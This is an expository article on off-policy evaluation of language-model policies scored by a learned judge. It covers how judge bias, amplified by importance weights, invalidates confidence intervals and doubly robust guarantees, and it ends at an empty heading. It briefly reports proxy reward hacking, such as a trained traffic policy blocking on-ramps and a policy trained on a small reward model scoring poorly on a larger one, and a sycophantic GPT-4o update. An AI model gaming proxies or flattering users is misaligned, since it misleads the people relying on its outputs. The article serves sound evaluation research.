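# Off-policy evaluation when rewards come from a learned judge

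## The quantity to be estimated and the data at hand

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new decision rule would perform, using data that an older rule produced. The methods come from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers now apply them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The reward for an LLM's response is often a score from a second model, because human grading is slow and expensive. An off-policy estimate normally comes with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for random variation in the sample. The usual interval does not account for the grading model's errors, which can be larger than that variation.

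### Policies, values and intervals

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability to every possible action. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt x, the action a is the complete response, and the policy is the language model. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses this setup. The model's settings are also part of the policy. For example, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treated one Llama model under two system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) as two policies.

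The policy that produced the records is the logging policy, π0. Its logged data set has one row per interaction, with the prompt, the response, a score and, if the operator kept it, the probability π0(a|x) of that response. The candidate under consideration is the target policy, π. Its value is the mean reward that its responses would receive:

V(π) = E[Y], where x comes from the usual stream of prompts, a comes from π(·|x), and Y is the reward for that response.

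Y is the reward of interest, such as an expert's verdict that an answer is good (1) or not (0). It is usually called the gold label, and sometimes the "oracle label". Many off-policy methods relate the target policy π to the logging policy π0 through the importance weight, w = π(a|x)/π0(a|x). A response four times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy has a weight of 4 and counts four times in a reweighted average.

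The direct way to estimate V(π) is to deploy the target policy to users and average the gold labels. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objections, with robotics, marketing and medicine in mind: running an untried policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. Xiang and colleagues also cite cost and risk for language models. Jiang and Li add that anyone who wants a guarantee before deployment needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. One rule in the literature is to accept a new policy only if the lower end of the interval around its estimated value exceeds a required minimum.

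A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment. The share of repetitions in which the range does contain the true value is the coverage. Suppose that experts grade 1,000 responses from a policy whose true value is 0.52. The standard error of their average grade is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 0.016, and the usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, about ±0.03. Four times as many responses would halve the width. The procedure is the same whoever does the grading, so applying it to scores from a model gives an interval for the mean of those scores.

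### Why a judge stands in for people

A judge is a model that supplies a cheap score S in place of the gold label. It may be a reward model, trained on human preferences to score responses, or a general-purpose LLM instructed to grade them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five LLM judges under nine ways of reducing their biases. The best configuration with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per evaluation, and the best with Claude Sonnet 4 about $0.015. At those prices, 100,000 judgments cost between $100 and $1,500. Human labels are scarcer, and Xiang and colleagues add that they tend to lag behind, so that by the time annotators have graded one model, the developer wants to evaluate its successor.

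Judges agree with people often enough to be tempting substitutes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences. Excluding ties, the judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

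A judge's errors bias the estimate of a policy's value unless they cancel out. The error on one response is S − Y, and its mean over a policy's responses is the judge's bias for that policy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. The fraction of answers marked correct estimates how often the judge gives that mark, not, in general, the model's accuracy. In the paper's extreme case, the judge passes every answer, so the fraction is 1 however bad the model is.

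Logged judge scores differ from what V(π) measures in two ways. They were given to responses from the logging policy, and the target policy would have produced a different mix. They also come from the judge, whereas V(π) is a mean of gold labels. Both differences can exist even when the prompts are the same.

### A running example

In an invented example, a chatbot gives either short or long responses. The logging policy gives short responses 80% of the time, and the target policy 20%. These shares are the same for every prompt, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Gold labels and judge scores are binary, with 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one.

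| | Short responses | Long responses | Logging policy π0 | Target policy π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share under π0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Share under π | 0.2 | 0.8 | | |
| Importance weight w | 0.25 | 4 | | |
| P(Y=1, S=1): good, judge passes it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| P(Y=1, S=0): good, judge fails it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(Y=0, S=1): bad, judge passes it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
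| P(Y=0, S=0): bad, judge fails it | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Mean gold label | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.58** | **0.52** |
| Mean judge score | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.62** | **0.68** |
| Judge's bias | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Each policy's column is the average of the short and long columns, weighted by that policy's shares. For example, the target policy's value is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52.

The target policy has a lower true value than the logging policy (0.52 versus 0.58) but a higher mean judge score (0.68 versus 0.62), so a developer who chose between them by judge score would deploy the worse policy.

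The judge is the same throughout, yet its bias is four times as large for the target policy. It wrongly fails 10% of all short responses and wrongly passes another 10%, so these errors cancel out. Among long responses, it still wrongly fails 10% but wrongly passes 30%, which means it passes 60% of the bad long responses, compared with 25% of the bad short ones. The log contains few long responses, so it shows little of this problem. An audit of the log would find that the judge agrees with the experts on 76% of responses and has a bias of 0.04, and many developers would probably accept such a judge.

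The example also shows the two gaps separately. The mean judge score in the log, 0.62, is a crude estimate of the target policy's value and is too high by 0.10. Of this error, 0.06 is the difference between the policies' true values and 0.04 is the judge's bias on the log. If the target policy answers the prompts itself and the judge scores the new answers, the first gap disappears, but the average score converges to 0.68, which is too high by 0.16. The error grows because the target policy produces more of the long responses that the judge scores incorrectly.

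Such reversals occur with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was higher by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma behind by 0.127 (95% interval −0.173 to −0.079), and a second judge gave nearly the same wrong estimate. Each model had answered the questions itself, so the error came from the judges' scores.

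The example assumes that the judge is too generous to long responses, but the evidence that judges do this is mixed. Soumik built pairs of answers in which the longer version, about 2.8 times the length, deserved no better than a tie, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with the difference in length on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including the same Llama and Gemini models. The two tests measure different things, because Soumik's pairs isolate added length, while length and quality vary together in MT-Bench pairs. The example only needs a feature that the judge overrates and the target policy produces more often, so formatting would also work. On Soumik's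 pairs with identical content, four of the five judges favoured the version with markdown (headings, lists, bold type) over plain prose by +0.40 to +0.76.

### Logs, fresh responses, or both

Textbook off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can run the target policy. Landesberg and Narayan point out that this assumption usually fails for language models, because generating text is cheap, while gold labels are expensive. They distinguish three situations by the data available.

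In the first, the evaluator has only the log, which is the natural case when a response changes what happens next. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a pilot of 23 sessions to estimate how other rules for choosing the coach's tools and style would have done. A user who hears different advice writes a different reply, which no one can recover afterwards. The researchers also lacked the coach's action probabilities, so they estimated them from the logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents, LLMs that take a series of actions in an environment. It treats the logging policy as unknown and trains a simulator on the logs, so that the target agent can act without using the real environment. An evaluator with only logs and judge scores has to deal with both gaps at once.

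In the second situation, the target policy produces fresh responses and the judge scores them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removes the last response, and has the candidate model write a new one. The rate of bad behaviour among the new responses is used to forecast the rate after release. OpenAI notes in its summary of the work that it can later check this forecast against real traffic. In a related exercise, OpenAI had five of its models each write a new final turn for roughly 100,000 public conversations from the WildChat collection, then graded the resulting half a million or so responses on 19 categories of misconduct. OpenAI cautions that old public conversations may not resemble current private ones, so the prompts can be a further source of error. This approach needs no importance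 weights because the responses already come from the target policy, but the judge's bias remains in full.

The third situation combines the two. Xiang and colleagues assume a modest set of old responses from the logging policy, all with human labels, and a larger set of new, unlabeled responses from the target policy. The judge scores both sets, but the evaluator can compare its scores with human labels only on the old responses. How well the judge's errors on the old responses predict its errors on the new ones depends on how the two policies differ. In the running example, they predict them poorly unless the evaluator looks at short and long responses separately.

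Gold labels may be available in any of the three situations, usually for a small sample of responses that also have judge scores. An evaluator can use this sample to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. In all three situations, Landesberg and Narayan first use a sample of the logging policy's responses to learn how judge scores relate to gold labels, even if the responses under evaluation are fresh. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend a further small gold sample from each target policy to check that the relation still holds there.

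### What "gold" means

A gold label is a label that somebody has decided to trust, and it can still be disputed. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the ground truth, and assume that the humans agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. In their main experiment on chatbot prompts, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5's scores as gold instead of human labels. Their judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model at about a sixteenth of the price. They say that in practice human raters or business outcomes would normally take GPT-5's place. Their experiment can show whether an interval covers the mean GPT-5 score, but not how well GPT-5's scores reflect users' judgments.

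A confidence interval can be valid only for the mean of the label used to compute it, so Fiedler advises evaluators to state which quantity they are estimating before they report a number. After an update to GPT-4o proved sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good" and that the small number of users in its live trials seemed to like the model. It also observed that user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, can favour agreeable responses. A developer who uses the thumbs-up as the gold label can get a valid interval for the rate of thumbs-up, but needs a different label to estimate how often the answers were correct.

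## Importance-sampling intervals built on judge scores

Importance sampling reweights logged responses so that they resemble the target policy's. It gives an unbiased estimate of V(π) when the log contains gold labels. If the log contains judge scores instead, it gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's mean judge score, and the usual confidence intervals describe only the precision of that estimate.

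### The estimator and the number it converges to

Suppose the log has n rows, each with a judge score Sᵢ and an importance weight wᵢ. The importance-sampling estimator is the average weighted score:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢSᵢ

Its expected value follows from a cancellation. The logging policy produces response a to prompt x with probability π0(a|x), and the weight divides by that same probability:

E_π0[wS] = E_x[ Σₐ π0(a|x) × (π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) × E[S|x,a] ] = E_x[ Σₐ π(a|x) × E[S|x,a] ] = E_π[S]

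Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, state this identity for a generic reward R between 0 and 1. It requires the logging policy to give some probability to every response that the target policy can produce. It requires nothing of the reward's meaning. With Y in the formula, the expected value is V(π). With S, it is

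E_π[S] = V(π) + E_π[S − Y],

which is the policy's value plus the judge's bias for that policy.

In the running example, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.70 = 0.68, the same as the expected judge score for fresh responses from the target policy. Reweighting corrects for the difference between the two policies but not for the judge's bias of 0.16.

The estimator can also be erratic in small samples. Take a log of ten responses that happens to contain six short ones, four of which the judge passes, and four long ones, three of which it passes. The estimate is (4 × 0.25 + 3 × 4)/10 = 1.3, which is impossible for an average of zeros and ones. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

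V̂_SN = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For the same ten responses it gives 13/17.5, or 0.74. It always stays within the range of the scores and usually varies less, but it has some bias in small samples. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) describes the direction of this bias. With a single observation the estimator returns that observation's reward, whose mean is the logging policy's value, and as data accumulate the estimate moves towards the target policy's value. With judge scores it moves towards the target policy's mean judge score, so both estimators converge to 0.68.

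Unequal weights also reduce precision. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, define the effective sample size as n/E[w²], with the expectation under the logging policy. Here E[w²] is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 10,000 logged responses give about as much precision as 3,077 responses from the target policy. The effective sample size can be much smaller for real language models. The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time). If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the target policy, the weight is about 130. The effective sample size depends only on n and the weights, so it does not reflect the judge's accuracy.

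### What the usual intervals assume about the reward

Most methods for computing intervals for these estimates treat the weighted rewards Xᵢ = wᵢSᵢ as independent draws whose mean is the quantity of interest. The methods differ in how they handle the spread of the draws.

The normal interval and the Student's t interval, which is slightly wider for small samples, both assume that the average is approximately normally distributed. Metelli and colleagues object that the standard error is calculated from a variance estimated on weighted data, and that this estimate is unreliable when a few weights are very large.

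The bootstrap replaces the normality assumption with resampling. The evaluator draws many new data sets from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and takes the interval from the spread of those estimates. As Hanna and colleagues explain, this works if the resampled estimates vary as real repetitions would, but a finite sample can't guarantee that. Each resampled row keeps its original judge score, so a bad response that the judge passed still counts as a pass in every resample that includes it. The bootstrap therefore captures chance variation in which responses entered the log but doesn't account for the judge's systematic errors.

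Concentration inequalities avoid assumptions about the distribution's shape. They need independent draws and a known range, which for nonnegative rewards runs from 0 to some maximum B. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

μ ≥ X̄ − B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance σ̂², which reduces the influence of the range:

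μ ≥ X̄ − √(2σ̂² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

In both, μ is the mean of the Xᵢ. It equals V(π) only if the recorded reward is the gold label.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, adapted these inequalities to sequences of decisions. Earlier off-policy methods for such problems gave estimates without confidence bounds. The data are trajectories, each a series of states, actions and rewards. The method rescales each trajectory's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the product of its actions' probability ratios. This product can be very large. In a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, a weighted reward could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316.

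The method caps every weighted reward at a threshold c, chosen on a separate twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original one. In the mountain-car data, the average weighted reward was 0.191. The method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave about −5.8 million and the empirical Bernstein inequality about −130,000. A second test used an advertising simulator trained on data from a large company's website, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. After 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 clicks per visitor, just above the old policy's true value of 0.0765.

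The central theorem requires the weighted rewards to be nonnegative and their expected value to be at most μ, the number to be bounded. If the judge is too harsh on the target policy's responses, the expected weighted score is below V(π), and the theorem still gives a valid but looser lower bound on V(π). If the judge is too generous, the expected weighted score exceeds V(π) and the theorem no longer applies. This happens in the running example, where the expected weighted score is 0.68 and V(π) is 0.52. Hanna and colleagues draw the same distinction for estimates from an incorrect model of the environment, where negative bias loosens a lower bound and positive bias makes it unsafe.

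A second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), compares three ways of computing the bound: the capped inequality, Student's t and a bootstrap with a correction for skew. It calls an algorithm "safe" if it returns a policy below a chosen minimum performance with probability at most δ, and "semi-safe" if that guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, such as normality. The paper tests the three methods on draws from a skewed distribution with a known mean, so sampling is the only source of error. At sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, the capped inequality never gave a lower bound above the true mean. The bootstrap did so about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test did so less often, approaching 5% as the sample grew. The paper describes the capped inequality as introducing no false assumptions, which is fair when the reward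 is a click and the company wants clicks. Using a judge score as a gold label adds an assumption, so even the capped inequality is no longer "safe" in the paper's sense.

Other bounds place different conditions on the weights. Metelli and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality to derive a bound that needs only a bounded reward and a finite E[w²]. Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the self-normalised estimator, assuming that the logging policy's probabilities are known and that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1. The second assumption fits classification better than conversation, where many answers may be good. Neither bound has a term for S − Y.

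The table gives the 95% lower bounds from four of the methods on the running example, calculated with B = 4 and with the sample mean and variance of wS equal to their expected values.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.459 | 0.610 | 0.658 |
| Hoeffding | 0.190 | 0.525 | 0.631 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −0.033 | 0.530 | 0.640 |
| Cantelli, from Metelli and colleagues | −0.106 | 0.432 | 0.601 |

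All four are below the true value of 0.52 at n = 100 and above it at n = 10,000. The cautious methods include the true value at larger log sizes only because their intervals are wider, and even they exclude it once the log is large enough.

Under an automatic deployment rule, this error would lead to the worse policy being deployed. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) deploy a new policy, such as a new ranking of search results, when its lower bound reaches the upper bound of the policy in use. They use the empirical Bernstein bound, with a range equal to the maximum reward divided by the smallest logging probability. With 20,000 judge scores from the running example's log, the target policy's lower bound is typically about 0.652 and the logging policy's upper bound about 0.631, so the rule would replace a policy whose true value is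 0.58 with one whose true value is 0.52. Their safety proof is correct for the reward they use, which in the search application is the click itself.

### Coverage when the estimate is biased

The probability that a normal interval contains the truth has a simple formula. Write b for the judge's bias under the target policy and s for the standard error of the estimate. In a large sample, V̂ is approximately V(π) + b + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The interval V̂ ± 1.96s contains V(π) when b + sZ is between −1.96s and 1.96s, that is, when Z is between −1.96 − b/s and 1.96 − b/s. Hence

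coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Coverage depends only on the ratio of bias to standard error. It is 95% when the bias is zero, 94% when the bias is a quarter of a standard error, 83% at one standard error, and 50% at 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single weighted score and n is the sample size. The bias does not depend on n, so the ratio grows with √n and coverage falls.

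In the running example, E[(wS)²] = 0.8 × 0.25² × 0.60 + 0.2 × 4² × 0.70 = 2.27. The variance of wS is therefore 2.27 − 0.68² ≈ 1.81, and σ is about 1.34. The corresponding figure for the self-normalised estimator is √E[w²(S − 0.68)²], or about 0.83.

| Logged responses | Typical interval, ordinary estimator | Coverage | Typical interval, self-normalised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.416 to 0.944 | 78% | 0.518 to 0.842 | 51% |
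| 1,000 | 0.597 to 0.763 | 4% | 0.629 to 0.731 | below 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.654 to 0.706 | practically 0% | 0.664 to 0.696 | practically 0% |

The ordinary estimator's coverage falls to 50% at about 270 responses. The self-normalised estimator is better by the usual criteria, but its coverage is lower at every sample size because its interval is narrower around the same wrong value. With 10,000 responses, the ordinary estimator's coverage stays near 92% only if the judge's bias under the target policy is at most half a standard error, or about 0.007.

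This also happens outside invented examples. Landesberg and Narayan measured 0% coverage for uncorrected intervals on chatbot prompts. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) found a close parallel in recommendation data with the direct method, which fits a model of the reward and averages its predictions over the target policy's actions. On a sample of about 10,000 real records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, the target policy's true click rate was 0.00420, below the direct method's 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474. Importance-sampling intervals were about twenty times as wide and contained the true rate. In synthetic data, the direct method's error stayed near 0.10 as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000. The researchers attribute such errors to a misspecified reward model with limited data on the relevant actions, and note that a richer model could reduce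 them. The importance-sampling intervals in this comparison had the advantage of using users' actual clicks, which a judge-scored log lacks.

### How the weights amplify judge error

The cancellation that gave the estimator's mean also applies to the judge's errors:

b = E_π[S − Y] = E_π0[w(S − Y)]

The bias is thus the mean error in the log, with each error multiplied by its weight. Since the weights average 1 under the logging policy, it splits into two parts:

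b = E_π0[S − Y] + Cov_π0(w, S − Y)

The first part is the judge's average error on the log, which an audit of the log can estimate. The second is the covariance between the weights and the judge's errors, which is positive when the judge overrates the responses that the target policy favours. In the running example, the two parts are 0.04 and 0.12, so three quarters of the bias comes from the covariance.

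A judge can have zero mean error on the log and still be biased under the target policy. Suppose this judge scored short responses 0.05 too low and still scored long ones 0.20 too high. Its mean error would be 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0 on the log, but 0.2 × (−0.05) + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.15 under the target policy. Subtracting the mean error on the log, even if it were measured precisely, would leave the 0.15 bias uncorrected.

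The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large the bias can be:

|b| ≤ √E_π0[(S − Y)²] × √E_π0[w²]

The first factor is the judge's root mean square error on the log, and the second is the most that the weights can amplify it. The judge in the example disagrees with the experts on 24% of logged responses, so the first factor is √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The second is √3.25 ≈ 1.80. The bound is therefore 0.88, while the actual bias is 0.16. Since the estimate is 0.68, an error of up to 0.88 leaves every value from 0 to 1 possible.

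The bound is so loose because it assumes every wrong verdict pushes the estimate in the same direction, while many of the judge's errors cancel out. A tighter bound uses the judge's mean error for each type of response, which is 0 for short responses and 0.20 for long ones. The root mean square of these errors under the logging policy is √(0.2 × 0.20²) ≈ 0.089, which gives a bound of 0.161, almost exactly the true bias. But the evaluator needs gold labels on both types to compute it, and a random sample of 100 logged responses would contain only about 20 long ones.

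### Why agreement on the log does not settle the matter

Developers often validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings on existing responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, analyse what such a correlation can guarantee. They study proxy rewards, which are stand-ins for the true reward, and call one "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r on the behaviour of a base policy. With the logging policy as the base, the judge score as the proxy and the gold label as the true reward, their main theorem reads:

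(V(π) − V(π0))/σ_Y ≥ (1/r) × [ (E_π[S] − E_π0[S])/σ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Here σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of gold labels and judge scores on the log, and χ² = E_π0[w²] − 1 measures the distance between the policies. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in judge score. The second is a penalty that grows with χ² and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

In the running example, the correlation r is about 0.50 and χ² is 2.25. The standardised improvement in judge score is 0.06/0.485 ≈ 0.12, and the penalty is about 1.30. The theorem guarantees only that the target policy's value is above −0.57, which is true of any policy. With the same standardised improvement and χ², r would have to exceed 0.996 for the theorem to rule out a loss.

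The risk is greatest when a developer has trained the target policy to score well with the judge. Training shifts probability towards highly scored responses, including those the judge overrates, so it tends to create the positive covariance between weights and errors. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. In a traffic simulation where the proxy was average speed, the trained policy made its vehicles block the motorway on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the language-model environment, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after unrestrained training,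 and 16.94 after training with a penalty on the χ² distance from the base policy. The larger model was only a substitute for human judgment, so these figures show that the two reward models disagreed, not how people would have rated the responses.

Lee, Dash and colleagues show that a proxy can agree with the outcome on individual responses and still rank policies in reverse order. They work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where an algorithm chooses which push notification to send and the outcome, such as a booking, may take weeks to arrive. In a synthetic version with five messages, they added the largest upward bias to the proxy for the worst message. The rank correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across individual events but −1 across the five messages' average scores. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst message and did 50% worse than random choice.

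The same reversal appeared on a public data set of forest types after the researchers gave rare classes extra weight in training, a common remedy for unbalanced data. The proxy was the classifier's confidence. At one setting it still had a correlation of +0.32 with correct classification, but the policy that maximised it was already 27% less accurate than always choosing the best single class. In Thumbtack's system, a same-day signal correlated with conversion across users, but across messages its correlation with conversion was about −0.8. Because there were only five messages, the researchers treat that figure as a warning sign.

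They also object to choosing a reward by its off-policy score. In one simulation, two rewards had the same best policy, but one was observable on every event and the other on only 10%. Their off-policy estimates were tied, but an algorithm learning step by step did up to 50 percentage points better early on with the always-observable reward. This second problem concerns learning speed, and it would remain even with a perfectly unbiased judge.

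Their proposed check compares the average proxy with the average outcome for each action. The running example fails it because long responses have the higher mean judge score but the lower mean gold label. A chatbot's responses don't come from a fixed list of five messages, so an evaluator must first decide how to group them, and grouping by topic could miss an error that depends on length. The researchers treat a clearly negative result as a reason to stop and a positive one only as permission to run a live test.

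## What doubly robust estimators do and do not protect against

Importance sampling relies entirely on the weights. A doubly robust estimator also uses a prediction of the reward, and it remains unbiased if either the weights or the prediction is correct. If the logged rewards are judge scores, this guarantee covers only the target policy's mean judge score, and the judge's bias remains in full.

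### The direct method and its correction

The direct method does without weights. The evaluator takes a function m(x,a) that predicts the reward for response a to prompt x, and averages its predictions over the responses that the target policy would give:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σ m(xᵢ, π), where m(x, π) = Σₐ π(a|x) m(x,a)

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) lists "regression adjustment" and "imputation" as other names for the direct method. A language model has too many possible responses to sum predicted rewards over all of them, so Xiang and colleagues sample responses from the target policy and average their predicted rewards.

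The bias of the direct method is the mean prediction error under the target policy. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, note that analysts typically fit the prediction without knowing the target policy. The prediction may then be accurate for responses that the target policy rarely gives and inaccurate for those it often gives. With the judge score as the prediction, the direct method's estimate in the running example is the target policy's mean judge score, 0.68.

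The doubly robust estimator uses the log to correct this error:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ, π) + ŵᵢ(Rᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Rᵢ is the reward recorded in row i, and ŵᵢ is the weight the evaluator uses, which may be only an estimate of the correct weight wᵢ. The first term is the direct method. The second is the average residual in the log, weighted so that the log resembles data from the target policy. Statisticians had already used the idea for incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits, which are decision problems with one action and one reward per context.

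### The proof and the reward it concerns

Suppose that m and ŵ are fixed before the evaluator looks at the log. Let r(x,a) = E[R|x,a] be the mean recorded reward, and let ρ = ŵ/w be the ratio of the weight used to the correct weight. Since E_π0[wh] = E_π[h] for any function h of the prompt and response,

E[V̂_DR] = E_π[m] + E_π0[ŵ(r − m)]
= E_π[m] + E_π[ρ(r − m)]
= E_π[r] + E_π[(1 − ρ)(m − r)]

The last term is the bias. It is the product of the error in the weights and the error in the prediction, so it is zero if the weights are correct (ρ = 1) or the prediction is correct (m = r). The proof also requires the same overlap between the policies as importance sampling. Dudík and colleagues derive the same formula, which reduces to two older methods, the direct method when ρ = 0 and importance sampling when m = 0.

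When the logging probabilities are unknown, the evaluator has to estimate them. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves that its doubly robust estimator converges to the right value if either the model of the logging policy or the model of the reward is correctly specified. According to Jiang and Li, such estimators are called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right.

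The estimator can also help when both the weights and the reward model are wrong. Suppose the running example's log contains gold labels, but the evaluator thinks the logging policy gave short responses 70% of the time instead of 80%. The weights become 0.29 and 2.67 instead of 0.25 and 4. Importance sampling on the gold labels then converges to 0.40, which is 0.12 too low, and the direct method with judge scores converges to 0.68, which is 0.16 too high. The doubly robust estimator converges to 0.57, which is only 0.05 too high. A third of the judge's bias remains because the weight for long responses is a third too small.

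The proof defines r as the mean of the recorded reward R and holds whatever R measures. E_π[r] equals V(π) if R is the gold label, but it equals V(π) plus the judge's bias under the target policy if R is the judge score. An evaluator can use a judge in two places in the formula, with very different results.

### The judge as the prediction

In the first use, m comes from the judge, and the residual uses gold labels from the log. In the running example, the expected correction is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 × (−0.20) = −0.16, so the estimate converges to 0.68 − 0.16 = 0.52, the true value.

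When the weights are correct, the choice of prediction affects only the precision of the estimate. The table compares five predictions, assuming that 1,000 logged responses have gold labels and that the average prediction under the target policy is known exactly.

| Prediction m | Direct method converges to | Doubly robust estimator converges to | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (importance sampling) | 0 | 0.52 | 0.037 |
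| Always 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.037 |
| Judge's verdict on each response | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.036 |
| Average judge score for each length | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.030 |
| Average gold label for each length | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.028 |

The judge's individual verdicts improve precision very little. They are wrong for 40% of long responses, and each wrong verdict adds a residual of 1 or −1 with a weight of 4. Averaging the scores by length removes much of this noise, though the averages are still biased. Even the correct averages leave a standard error of 0.028, because the gold labels of individual responses vary around them. The variance formula in Dudík and colleagues has a separate term for this variation, which no prediction can remove.

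Their experiments also used the true reward in the residual. They turned nine public classification data sets into decision problems by choosing a class at random for each item and recording only whether the choice was correct. The target policy was a trained classifier whose true error rate was known from the full labels. Over 500 repetitions, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method had a much larger bias because its linear model predicted the errors poorly.

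Xiang and colleagues include a doubly robust estimator of this kind as a baseline for language models, whose residuals are human labels minus judge predictions. In one test on RewardBench 2, a collection of responses with human preference annotations, they estimated how often a mix of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses would be preferred to responses from a pool of other models. Each judge had fewer than 15 billion parameters. The judges' predictions alone gave a mean absolute error of 0.26 with a weighted average and 0.30 with a majority vote. Adding the weighted residuals reduced these errors to 0.13 and 0.12.

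The weights limited the improvement. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier. They also proved that the correction can nearly vanish when the two policies overlap little. The correct weights average 1 over all possible logs, but most logs may lack the rare response with a huge weight and contain only responses with weights near zero. The correction is then close to zero, and the estimate stays near the direct method's. In the running example, a log of ten responses has an 11% chance of containing no long ones. The evaluator would then expect almost no correction and report about 0.68, even with a gold label in every row. Such an estimator is still unbiased, but most individual estimates may be far off.

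A recent estimator for ranked lists, such as search results, also keeps the prediction and the reward separate. Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, predict the reward at each position in the list and use the logged reward at that position in the residual. They prove that the estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the prediction is, provided the evaluator observes which items influence each reward. In simulations with 32,000 logged lists, adding the prediction reduced the mean squared error from 1.36 to 0.105. The logged rewards had no judge error, so the result supports using an imperfect prediction but does not show what would happen with imperfect rewards.

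### The judge as the observed reward

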